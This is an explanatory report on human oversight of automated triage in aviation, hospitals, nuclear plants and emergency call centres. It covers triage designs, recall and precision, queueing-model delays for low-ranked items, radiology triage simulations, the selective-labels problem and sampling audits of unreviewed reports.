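# Human oversight of AI triage and prioritisation in safety-critical operations

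## How automated triage works and where it is used

Triage is the sorting of incoming reports, alerts or cases by how soon a person will look at them, or whether anyone will. In medicine, where the word is most familiar, a nurse decides which patient sees a doctor first. Aviation authorities, hospitals, nuclear plants and emergency call centres also triage records, such as a pilot's account of a near miss, a note about a wrong dose or a worker's notice of a leaking valve. When software does part of the sorting, a person usually still decides what to do about each item they open, so the organisation can fairly say that a human is in charge. But whether that person catches a dangerous item depends a good deal on how the software sorted it.

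Organisations automate triage because of the volume of reports they receive. Staff and contractors of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once reviewed roughly 200,000 potential safety events a year by hand, which took about 50,000 staff hours, or 15 minutes per event. These figures come from *Training a Stronger Lens on Aviation Safety Risk*, published by MITRE, the research organisation that developed the software meant to take over the first pass. *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a write-up from the nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, reports that a typical US nuclear plant receives 10,000 or more entries a year in its corrective action program, which collects workers' reports of anything from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe operating condition. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues,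 2026) cites a count of over 4.4 million patient safety reports in England between 2020 and 2022. Most such reports are minor, but organisations want them because small events sometimes come before large ones, and a hospital that persuades its staff to report more also has more reports to review.

Triage of reports predates machine learning. Often the person who files a report also grades it, and NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)*, a bulletin on incident data, notes that hospitals can use the harm grade to look at the most serious events first. But the grades are unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite research in which severity ratings varied with the reporter's job and familiarity with the scale. At the Swedish Medical Products Agency, assessors review reports of drug side effects in order of priority, but a potentially serious report gets no priority if the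 sender didn't label it serious. To address this problem, *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* tries to predict seriousness from the free text.

### One report, from submission to closure

Suppose a nurse finds that an infusion pump has run too fast and that the patient is drowsy. To submit a report, she opens the hospital's incident reporting system, describes the event in a few lines and picks a severity grade.

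A program then reads the description and gives it a score, a number or category that determines the report's place in the queue. Chen and colleagues trained their ranking models on past reports whose severity the hospital had already settled, and the models produce a continuous number. The program uses only the nurse's description, not the patient's chart, so a terse entry such as "rate corrected, patient monitored" could get a lower score than the event deserves.

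The score then determines the report's place in the worklist, the queue of items waiting for a human reviewer. At the Canadian hospital system whose records Chen and colleagues used, a patient safety specialist screens reports for possible high severity. The models would put the reports most likely to be severe at the top of her list, though the researchers tested them on stored records, not on a live queue. If the specialist thinks the pump event may be severe, she passes it to a committee of clinicians, safety specialists and managers. The committee decides how severe it was, which helps determine whether the hospital investigates. If the specialist doesn't think it may be severe, she does not pass it on, and the hospital eventually treats the matter as closed.

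Out of 101,239 reports from January 2017 to March 2025, specialists sent 2,675 to the committee, which judged 1,037 to be of high severity. The other 98,564 were closed without a formal grade. Chen and colleagues counted these as not severe when they tested their models on the full set, but they warn that some may have been severe. A program trained on such records can repeat past mistakes, because it treats a severe report that was wrongly closed as an example of a harmless one.

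### Four designs

Triage software can change what a reviewer sees in four ways: it can add a flag to an unchanged queue, reorder the queue, close or filter out low-scoring items, or suppress a signal at its source. Only the first guarantees that a person still sees everything.

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti monitors every medical call to the city's emergency line and sends the dispatcher a message when a call seems to suit a nurse-staffed advice line. The dispatcher is also on the call and can ignore the message without penalty. The fire department's medical director credited the prompts with an increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later put that increase at 32%, lower than the 50% given in a company news release. Callers sent to the nurse line may wait hours for an ambulance,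 so the main concern in Seattle is a mistaken prompt, unlike in most triage, where it is a missed flag.

Reordering a worklist keeps every item in it, but whether someone reads the last item depends on staffing. If 40 reports arrive each day and staff read 40, a low score delays a report by a few hours. If staff read only 30, the ten with the lowest scores wait until the next day, when new reports with higher scores go ahead of them. Some may never be read, even though nobody decided to skip them.

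In filtering, the organisation sets a score or rank below which people do not review items, or do not review them promptly. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes a narrow filter for calls about car crashes. It operates only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that the centre already knows about. An automated voice asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer but "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human. Callers who answer "yes" are told that responders know about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they are involved or can add information, but may otherwise hang up. The centre keeps the recording. The filter is fairly careful, but it would still miss a second crash 100 metres away if the caller mistook it for the first.

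Silencing happens earlier than any of these, before there is an item to put in a queue. A nurse mutes a monitor, an engineer widens an alarm limit, or a designer sets conditions under which a warning stays off. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, withholds some alerts near the ground, below heights that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calls "inhibit altitudes" in *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). Silencing is often justified, because an alarm that sounds constantly distracts people from their work. But a silenced alarm may leave no record to check, unlike a filtered call in New Orleans, which leaves a recording.

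An organisation can move gradually from one design to another without buying new software. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which writes guidance on drug safety, describes such a path in its Working Group XIV report, *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* (2025). People check a high proportion of the output at first, and as confidence grows the organisation may consider checking fewer items, less often or less deeply. The report distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, where person and machine reach the decision together, from "human-on-the-loop" ones, where the machine produces a result alone and a person checks it. Flagging fits the first description well, but filtering fits the second only if someone checks what the filter removed.

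### Recall, precision and prevalence

A hypothetical organisation receives 10,000 reports a year. Fifty are serious cases, meaning that a competent reviewer with full information would say they need prompt action. Software ranks the reports and staff read the top 1,000.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read (top 1,000) | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |
| Unread | 5 | 8,995 | 9,000 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

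Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of serious cases that the system places above the cut-off, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are serious, here 45 of 1,000, or 4.5%. Prevalence is the share of reports in a given pile that are serious. It is 0.5% across all 10,000 reports and about 0.06%, or one in 1,800, in the unreviewed remainder, the 9,000 that no person has read. The five serious reports in that remainder are missed cases, or false negatives.

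A thousand reports drawn at random would include about five serious ones, so the ranking lets staff find nine times as many in the same reading time. The proportions are plausible, since about 1% of reports in the Canadian records were of known high severity. Accuracy alone is a poor measure when serious reports are this rare, because a program that called every report harmless would be right 99.5% of the time and find no serious cases.

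Low precision also burdens the reviewer, because about 21 of every 22 reports they open are not serious. Finding the last five cases would take much more reading. If they are scattered at random through the remaining reports, reading another 1,000 would find about half a case on average, and finding all five would take about 7,500. A decent ranking should do better than random, with the missed cases not far below the cut-off. But it may do worse, because odd wording or a missing detail can put a serious report at the very bottom.

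### How a serious case gets lost

The consequences of missing the five cases depend on whether staff eventually read the whole list. If they do, a low score causes a delay, and a report of a contaminated drug batch could be read in the third week instead of on the first day. If they stop at the cut-off, nobody reads the report, and the hospital may learn of the batch only when it harms another patient.

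Suppressed cases are missing from the count. The 50 serious cases in the table are only those that arrived as reports. If silenced alarms and automatic filters had kept another ten from arriving, staff would have seen 45 of 60, a true recall of 75%, but recall calculated from the organisation's records would still be 90%.

Reviewers can also misjudge and close some of the 45 serious reports that the ranking did put in front of them. If they close five, the whole operation catches 40 of 50, or 80%, although the software's recall has not changed. Long runs of harmless reports make this mistake more likely. Automation bias, a person's tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence, does too. For example, a reviewer who sees a middling score may read the text less closely. *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* suggests inserting simulated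 false positives into training exercises as one countermeasure. This may teach people to reject a bad flag, but it gives them no practice at recognising a serious report that has no flag.

Some dangers are visible only across many reports. Thirty wards might each report that a certain model of pump runs a few per cent fast. Each report is minor and correctly scored low, so none belongs among the 50 serious cases, and a ranking with perfect recall would still leave all thirty unread. Finding the faulty pump takes aggregate review, which looks for patterns across many items. Drug safety has done this by computer since the late 1990s with disproportionality analysis, a statistical check on whether a drug and a reaction are reported together more often than would be expected if they were unrelated. Health Tech World's *NHS trials AI tool to detect patient safety risks* reported plans for a similar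 system in English maternity care, which would monitor data almost as it came in and alert staff when stillbirths, newborn deaths or brain injuries were unusually common.

### Three overseers

"Human oversight" can refer to three different jobs, and an organisation may have filled only one of them. A reviewer judges each item the system presents. An auditor judges the ranking, mainly by reading a sample of the lowest-ranked items. A manager sets the cut-off, which determines how many items go unread.

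Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the 1,000 reports she sees cannot catch the five serious ones among the 9,000 she doesn't. Only an auditor would find them. Chen and colleagues propose that future research include an independent review of a sample of the reports that specialists did not escalate. The CIOMS working group goes further for drug reports. If a program that detects seriousness misses some serious cases, people could review everything it classed as non-serious until they understand and fix the fault. A manager may set the cut-off at 1,000 simply because the staff have time for no more. In the example, that cut-off misses one serious case in ten, but the manager cannot know this without figures from an auditor.

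Seattle's fire department fills these jobs unevenly. It stresses that the dispatcher has the "ultimate authority" over each call, which is the reviewer's role. But it told Beekman that it had no metrics to share on whether the software improves outcomes for callers, and the city does not track how long people sent to the nurse line wait for an ambulance. The department does use Corti's software to audit its dispatchers. It first used the software to check whether they had asked the right questions on completed calls, because staff could review only a small percentage of those calls.

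### Present uses

In aviation, the FAA's ARIA program scores aircraft encounters from radar data and sends those past a threshold to quality-assurance reviewers, according to a 2026 NTSB accident report. At NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, by contrast, experts first screen written reports and alert those concerned to anything critical, and analysts then merge duplicates and code the records.

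Shipping is at an earlier stage. In the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025), language models filled in missing fields, such as causes, for 19,161 near-miss and hazard reports from eight companies. The models labelled stored records for aggregate review and were not used to prioritise anyone's work.

Nuclear operators are trying to automate part of the daily screening meeting, where a panel of senior plant staff spends many hours each week reviewing condition reports. The utility Xcel developed machine-learning models to help with this screening. *MIRACLE*, by Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues, presents a program that gives each report a confidence score for describing a "condition adverse to quality", the kind of problem that US plants must promptly identify and correct. The program's sellers advertise savings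 equal to several full-time staff, but a plant that cuts those staff will have fewer people to review low-scoring reports.

Much of the recent work on hospital incident reports consists of tests on past records, like that of Chen and colleagues. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* describes another such test, in which researchers had a language model sort reports from a Swedish region into medication-related and other. In radiology, software examines scans as they arrive and marks or moves up those with a suspected urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain. The radiologist normally still reads every scan, so if the software misses a finding, the reading is usually only delayed.

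Some of the longest-running automated triage systems handle reports of drug side effects. According to CIOMS's *Working groups* page, the surge in reports during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns sped up automation at regulators and companies. The CIOMS working group's 2025 report lists the Swedish regulator and pharmaceutical companies among those that routinely use automated triage of individual reports, but it describes much of the research and development in the field as experimental.

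Emergency call centres differ mainly in which calls they use software for. Peel Regional Police in Ontario introduced an AI tool for non-emergency calls. By its own count, the force received more than 273,000 of these in 2025, nearly 31% of all its calls. New Orleans uses software on the emergency line itself, but its communication district says the tool does little and called a July newspaper account "highly inaccurate", according to Northeastern University's *911 gets an AI assist*. Seattle's medical director told a symposium in 2025 that the next step was to turn the prompts on for "higher-acuity calls", those from sicker patients.

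## What queueing models predict about delay

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long each item in a worklist will wait for a reviewer. It assumes simpler conditions than those in any real hospital or control room, but it shows where the time saved on flagged items comes from.

### One reviewer and a flag

Suppose one reviewer finishes reading each item before starting the next, and items arrive at random at a steady average rate. The total load, r, is the share of her time spent reading, and h is the share spent reading flagged items. W0 is the average time left on her current item when a new one arrives, counted as zero if she is idle.

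Without software, the reader takes items in order of arrival. A new item waits an average of W0 for the reader to finish the current item, and then waits for everything already in the queue. On average, r minutes of reading arrive each minute and stay in the queue for W minutes, so the queue holds r × W minutes of reading. The average wait is therefore W = W0 + rW, which gives W = W0/(1 − r).

With software, a flagged item waits only for the current reading and for flagged items already in the queue, so its average wait is W0/(1 − h). An unflagged item waits for the current reading, for all items already in the queue, and for any flagged items that arrive while it waits, so its average wait is W0/((1 − h)(1 − r)). Both formulas are special cases of one that Odoni's *Queueing Systems* (2006), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives for any number of priority classes.

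Suppose readings average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, meaning that many are short and a few are long. A reading in progress then has 10 minutes left on average, however long it has already taken. The reviewer is busy 90% of the time, so W0 is 9 minutes. Let h be 0.1, so the software flags one item in nine.

| Item | Formula | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Any item, first come first served | W0/(1 − r) | 90 |
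| Flagged | W0/(1 − h) | 10 |
| Unflagged | W0/((1 − h)(1 − r)) | 100 |

If the software's recall is 90%, nine in ten serious cases wait 10 minutes, and the one it misses waits 100. The average wait for serious cases falls from 90 minutes to 19, a 79% improvement, but the missed case waits 10 minutes longer than it would have without the software. A hospital that reported only the average would hide this longer wait.

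Ten extra minutes may not sound like much. The delay is small because eight items in nine are unflagged and share it between them.

### Ranking on a continuous score

Many systems give each item its own score instead of a yes-or-no flag, as Chen and colleagues' models for incident reports do. In Odoni's formula, this is equivalent to a very large number of priority classes. An item's average wait becomes W0/(1 − a)², where a is the load of all items ranked above it.

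In the same example, the top item waits 9 minutes and the middle one about 30. The lowest-ranked item waits W0/(1 − r)², or 900 minutes (15 hours). About three-quarters of items wait less than the original 90 minutes, but those in the bottom twentieth wait more than seven hours.

How long a missed case waits depends on how badly the software misjudged it. Compared with review in order of arrival, a serious report ranked just below the middle still reaches the reviewer sooner, but one ranked at the very bottom waits ten times as long.

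These waits are also very sensitive to staffing. If the load rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the first-come wait roughly doubles, to 190 minutes, but the lowest-ranked item's wait rises from 900 minutes to 3,800 (more than two and a half days). Odoni gives a similar example without any ranking, for a runway that can handle 48 aircraft an hour. Adding 1% more traffic lengthens the average wait by about 3% when 30 aircraft arrive an hour, and by about 19% when 45 do.

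### The conservation law

Reordering a queue doesn't reduce the amount of reading in it. Kleinrock (1965) proved a precise version of this in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*. If each group's load is multiplied by its average wait, the sum of the results is the same whatever order the reviewer uses. In the example, the flagged items have a load of 0.1 and an average wait of 10, and the unflagged items have a load of 0.8 and an average wait of 100, so the sum is 81. Reading in order of arrival gives 0.9 × 90, which is also 81.

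The law holds when the ordering ignores how long each item will take to read and the reviewer never sits idle while items wait. If flagged and unflagged items take equally long on average, the unweighted average wait also stays at 90 minutes. Triage then helps only by shifting delay from items where it is dangerous to items where it is harmless.

According to a theorem in Odoni, reviewers can minimise the total harm from waiting by dividing the harm from a minute's delay to each item by the time the item takes to read, then reading the items with the highest ratios first. A moderately serious report that takes two minutes to read can therefore belong ahead of a more serious one that takes forty. Ranking by predicted severity alone can put the two in the wrong order because it doesn't account for reading time.

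Removing items from the queue reduces the work, which makes filtering tempting. If software closed a tenth of the items in the example without anyone reading them, the load would fall from 0.9 to 0.81 and the first-come, first-served wait would fall from 90 minutes to about 43. However, the waiting-time figures would not include any serious cases among the closed items.

### When arrivals exceed capacity

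All the formulas so far apply only when the load is below 1. Above that, items arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, and the order in which she reads them determines which ones she never reaches.

When items arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, reading in order of arrival makes every item wait longer and longer, and everyone notices. If she follows a strict ranking instead, waits at the top of the list hardly change. If the load in the example rises to 1.2 while the flagged load stays at 0.1, the flagged wait rises from 10 minutes to about 11, according to Odoni's version of the formula for overloaded queues. A manager who monitored only how quickly staff open flagged items would therefore see little reason to worry.

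In an overloaded queue, the lowest classes have "no chance of service", according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities*. *Priority queues with bursty arrivals of incoming tasks* (2008) gives the score below which items wait forever when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It equals the excess of arrivals over capacity, divided by arrivals. In the earlier case of 40 reports a day and staff who can read 30, that score is 0.25, so reordering suppresses the lowest-scoring quarter of reports, which staff never read.

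Temporary overload is less harmful. A radiology department may fall behind during the day and catch up at night, so low-ranked scans wait until night to be read.

### A simulation of chest X-rays

Simulations can include daily rhythms and uneven workloads that simple formulas leave out. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) described an early simulation of AI triage in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*. They recorded when a German university hospital took and reported 1,408 chest X-rays over two weeks, and they annotated 600 more to estimate how common each finding was. From these data they simulated 11,000 days of work, or about a million X-rays, with a virtual radiologist who emptied the worklist once every 24 hours.

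A neural network looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency. The most urgent was pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, which appeared in 3.8% of images. The researchers compared reading in order of arrival with several versions of the ranking, and measured the time from taking an X-ray to finishing its report. For pneumothorax, they found:

| Reading order | Average (minutes) | Longest (minutes) |
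|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI ranking, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| AI ranking, few missed cases | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| AI ranking with a maximum waiting time | 38.5 | 979 |
| Perfect ranking | 30.3 | 320 |

The AI ranking more than halved the average time but increased the longest time by almost five hours, because the network missed some cases and placed them towards the end of the list. For congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, the longest time rose from 916 to 2,018 minutes.

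When Baltruschat and colleagues made the network more sensitive, the share of pneumothorax cases it missed fell from 18% to 5%, but the longest simulated delay rose slightly, from 1,178 to 1,293 minutes. In a million X-rays, a 5% miss rate still leaves about 1,900 missed cases, enough for a few to arrive when the backlog is unusually long. The more sensitive setting also raised the false-alarm rate for pneumothorax from 5% to 20%, which put more images ahead of the missed cases. The increase in the longest delay may mean little, however, because the longest of so many simulated delays depends partly on chance.

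As a remedy, the researchers set a maximum waiting time, after which the program moved an X-ray to the front of the list. This reduced the longest time for pneumothorax to 979 minutes and added only about three minutes to the average. The researchers describe this as a return to the current standard, but 979 minutes is about an hour and a half longer than the longest time without AI. For congestion, the longest time was 1,357 minutes, more than seven hours longer than without AI.

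A maximum waiting time works even when the software fails to detect its ranking errors, but it requires spare capacity. In a permanently overloaded queue, every low-ranked item eventually reaches the limit, and the front of the list fills with overdue items. New urgent cases must then compete with them, which reduces the benefit of ranking.

A gentler alternative is to let every item's priority grow as it waits, with flagged items gaining priority faster. In the earlier example, if flagged items gained priority twice as fast, they would wait about 52 minutes and unflagged ones about 95. At ten times the rate, the waits would be about 19 and 99 minutes. In *Computer network optimization using the power metric for multiple flows*, Tsai and Kleinrock study this and another family of compromises between strict priority and order of arrival, partly because a steady stream of high-priority work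 can delay the rest indefinitely.

The 2020 network is old, and its designers expected it to do worse on the hospital's mostly inpatient population than on the mainly outpatient images it had learned from. Better software would bring the results closer to the last row of the table. But even perfect ranking lengthened the longest times for findings low on the urgency list. A mass, which can be a tumour, ranked seventh of the eight. Its longest time rose from 902 minutes to 1,301, although its average fell from 81 minutes to 53.

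### The FDA models

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears AI triage tools for radiology, built a more general model called QuCAD. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which represents a clinic with one or two radiologists and a tool that looks for a single disease. When a flagged scan arrives, a radiologist who is reading an unflagged one stops and returns to it later. True emergencies interrupt the reading of any other scan, with or without the tool.

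In the main example, 10% of patients have the disease, readings average 10 minutes, and the tool catches 95% of diseased patients while wrongly flagging about 12% of the others. With one radiologist and a load of 0.3, the tool saves the average diseased patient about two minutes. At a load of 0.8, it saves about 36 minutes of an ordinary 40-minute wait. Adding a second radiologist reduces the saving because the queue is shorter.

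With these settings, a flagged scan waits about 2 minutes and an unflagged one about 50. The 5% of diseased patients whom the tool misses therefore account for more than half of the total time that diseased patients spend waiting.

Thompson and colleagues also convert minutes saved into outcomes for stroke patients, using an estimate that 3.9% of patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they are treated. They scale this estimate in proportion to time, so delaying one patient by 100 minutes counts the same as delaying ten patients by 10 minutes each. For a condition with a narrow treatment window, the single long delay could be much worse.

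A model with one disease can't show what happens to patients with a different urgent condition. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 87 AI triage tools for radiology, most of them for a single condition, and clinics had begun to run several together. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to cover several tools in a version called multi-QuCAD.

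The main scenarios involve brain scans and three conditions: a blocked large artery, bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering (subdural) and bleeding in the space around the brain (subarachnoid). The simulated tools have the average accuracy of FDA-cleared products, and every reading takes 30 minutes on average. The results for each setting come from 1,000 simulations of 10,000 patients.

In the first scenario, the AI tool looked only for blocked arteries. Patients with a blocked artery waited less and those with subdural bleeding waited longer, but the gain per patient was always larger than the loss, as the conservation law would suggest when a small group moves ahead of a large one. Setting the tool to flag more scans helped at first, but beyond a false-alarm rate of about 20%, the gain shrank and the delay for subdural bleeding rose towards 50 minutes.

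Adding a tool for subdural bleeding benefited both groups. The researchers then added patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which they ranked as more urgent than subdural bleeding but for which there was no tool. These patients waited significantly longer than they would have without any AI. Ranking the flagged scans by urgency barely changed this delay, because most subarachnoid cases had no flag.

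The formulas at the start of this section give a rough size for the effect. At a load of 0.8, if the radiologist finishes each scan before starting another, the ordinary wait is two hours. The two tools cut the average wait for the conditions they look for by about 80 minutes and add about 20 minutes to the wait for subarachnoid bleeding. Mastrianni and colleagues found that letting flagged scans interrupt the radiologist made both the savings and the delays about a quarter larger at this load.

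Surprisingly, false alarms can shorten delays. The tool for subdural bleeding examined the same type of scan that shows subarachnoid bleeding, so it sometimes flagged a subarachnoid case by mistake. With enough of these mistakes, the tool shortened the wait for subarachnoid patients instead of lengthening it. A hospital that upgraded to a more precise tool could therefore make these patients wait longer, even though the tool was never meant to find their condition.

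Unlike the delay from an ordinary missed case, the delay to these patients can occur when the tool works exactly as designed and has excellent measured recall, because recall for subdural bleeding does not count subarachnoid bleeding. An evaluation limited to the two targeted conditions would have found only shorter delays.

### Where the assumptions fail

Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data with which to check the version of their model with several tools. Their formulas and simulations agree with each other, mostly to within 10%, which is good evidence that they did the calculations correctly. But both methods share most of their assumptions about how radiologists work.

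Fixed reading speed is among the most doubtful of these assumptions. Both FDA models assume that the software doesn't change how long a scan takes to read, and Baltruschat and colleagues drew reading speeds from hospital records made without AI. In a busy clinic, even a small change would greatly affect waits. If checking the software's output added one minute to each 10-minute reading in the first example, the load would rise from 0.9 to 0.99 and the first-come, first-served wait from 90 minutes to about 18 hours. In practice, the reviewer would probably hurry before the queue got that long, and the models don't account for how hurrying affects accuracy.

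Arrivals are also rarely as regular as the formulas require. In *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues examined emails, library loans, web visits, a stockbroker's trades and the letters of Darwin, Einstein and Freud. They found bursts of activity separated by long gaps, where a constant-rate model would predict fairly even spacing. Incident reports may well arrive in bursts too, for instance after a storm or a software failure. Bursts lengthen queues even when the average load stays the same, so the waits in the first example are probably too short for a service that receives reports this way.

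The models also assume that reviewers follow the order on the screen. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the pattern in their data to people choosing tasks by their own sense of priority, doing most quickly and leaving a few for a very long time. A radiologist may pick the easy scans, or ignore flags from a tool that has been wrong all morning. If the reviewer in the first example ignored the flags, the wait for flagged cases would rise from 10 minutes back to 90. Measured reporting times in hospitals, and trials such as LungIMPACT, which tested AI prioritisation of chest X-rays, can show how far practice departs from the model.

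In the basic formulas, priorities stay fixed from arrival, but a patient with a low score at noon may be much sicker by three. Staff can sometimes correct for this from outside the queue, as when a ward doctor phones to ask for a scan to be read at once. Baltruschat and colleagues describe a riskier workaround, in which the doctors who ordered the X-rays respond to slow reports by trying to rule out critical findings themselves, and may overlook subtle ones.

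The FDA models measure delay only until a radiologist first opens the scan, so a serious case counts as dealt with at that point, whether or not the radiologist recognises it.

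## Why missed cases are hard to count

The queueing models take the software's miss rate as given, but an organisation has to measure its own, and it can't do that from its ordinary records. In the example of 10,000 reports, the records show only the 45 serious cases that staff found in the top 1,000, all of which the software had flagged. Recall calculated from those records is 45 out of 45, or 100%, although true recall is 90%. The calculation would still give 100% if the unread reports included 500 serious cases.

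### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a verified outcome, or label. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 with the example of bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have missed his trial date. Lenders have the same difficulty because they can observe repayment only among the applicants they accept, as Kozodoi and Lessmann (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Child-maltreatment hotlines are closer to a triage desk, and the outcome of a call becomes known only if a worker screens it in, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021).

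Doctors have called this problem verification bias for decades. A test can look more sensitive than it is when mainly patients with a suspicious result get the definitive test.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that a model's results on tested patients can be badly misleading about how it performs on untested ones. The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries, to predict which of them would receive a stent or bypass. They measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting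 serious cardiac events in the next 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

The proposed explanation is how doctors choose whom to test. They usually send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Many of these patients turn out to be ill, so a model trained only on tested patients can learn that a normal-looking ECG is a bad sign. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, since a cardiac event within 30 days is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that are visible on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, so the change of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

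In the Canadian incident reports that Chen and colleagues used, only escalated reports had a formal grade. If specialists escalated some blandly worded reports because a colleague had phoned about them, a model trained only on graded reports could learn to treat bland wording as a sign of severity.

Statistical corrections often fail here, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. A common correction gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but a strict cut-off may leave no such cases.

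### Auditing the unreviewed remainder

Reading the flagged reports more carefully doesn't help either. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with a comparison. Two hospitals could have identical reports and identical verdicts on the top 1,000, even if none of the other 9,000 reports is serious at one hospital and all of them are at the other. Any calculation based only on verdicts above the cut-off gives the same answer for both hospitals, so someone has to read reports from below the cut-off to rule out the worse case.

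In large lawsuits, software sorts documents by likely relevance, and lawyers may never read those it ranks low. To check for omissions, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and estimate "elusion", the share of all discarded documents that are relevant. The US court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021) sets out this method and gives an example in which elusion is about 0.06%.

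Suppose an auditor reads 300 reports chosen at random from 9,000 unread ones, five of which are serious. Each serious report has a 29 in 30 chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about (29/30)⁵, or 84%, so the auditor has only a 16% chance of finding any.

For a 95% chance, the sample size n must satisfy (1 − n/9,000)⁵ = 0.05. The fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.549, so n is 9,000 × 0.451, or about 4,060. At the 15 minutes per event that FAA reviewers once needed, reviewing the sample would take about 1,000 hours.

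The auditor will therefore probably find no serious reports in a sample of 300. If p is the share of unread reports that are serious, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is close to e^(−300p) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when 300p equals −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so a sample with no serious reports puts the 95% upper limit on p at about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n harmless items, the limit is about 3/n. If 1% of the 9,000 unread reports were serious, 90 would have been missed, and recall would be 45 out of 135, or 33%.

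The table applies Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's exact method to larger samples. The last two columns show how bad the situation could be while a sample still had at least a 5% chance of containing no missed cases.

| Unread reports sampled | Chance of finding any of the 5 | Most missed cases if none found | Lowest recall if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16% | 87 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 25 | 64% |
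| 2,000 | 72% | 11 | 80% |
| 4,060 | 95% | 4 | 92% |

The first row gives 87 instead of 90 because the rule of three ignores the limited size of the pile.

A cleverer procedure could reduce the reading only slightly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of reports that an auditor must read, even if the auditor uses the reports already read to choose the next one. In the example, if there are no missed cases, an audit that reliably rules out five or more must read at least about 1,700 of the unread reports on average. Only an added assumption about where the missed cases lie could lower that figure.

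When an audit finds only one missed case, the total number missed remains uncertain. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, used a language model to discard irrelevant records. An audit of 207 discarded records found one that the model should have kept, a rate of 0.48% with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 2.66%. At that rate, the 1,860 discarded records that nobody audited would include about nine mistakes, but the true number could be anywhere from none to about 50.

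Some lawyers instead sample the whole collection and check what share of its relevant documents the software found. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. The example organisation receives 50 serious reports a year, so it would need every report from almost eight years to reach that number.

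*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) gives a rule with a more modest aim, which needs only 14 randomly sampled relevant documents. Reviewers read down the ranking until they have passed all 14. If recall at that point were below 80%, the chance of having passed all 14 would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. But in the example, finding 14 serious reports by random sampling would still mean reading about 2,800 reports, and reviewers might then have to read far down the ranking to reach the last of the 14.

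These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every serious report. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents in which an expert had judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. The first-pass reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. If an auditor of safety reports overlooked serious cases at that rate, her chance of finding one in a sample of 300 would fall from 16% to about 11%. The risk may be greater in safety work, because people tend to overlook rare targets. A brief report may also contain too little information to judge, so the auditor may have to consult the patient's chart or call the ward.

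Expert judgement isn't a fixed standard either. Cormack and Grossman cite an archivist who judged the same documents twice. Of the documents he selected at least once, he selected only 60% to 81% both times, depending on the category.

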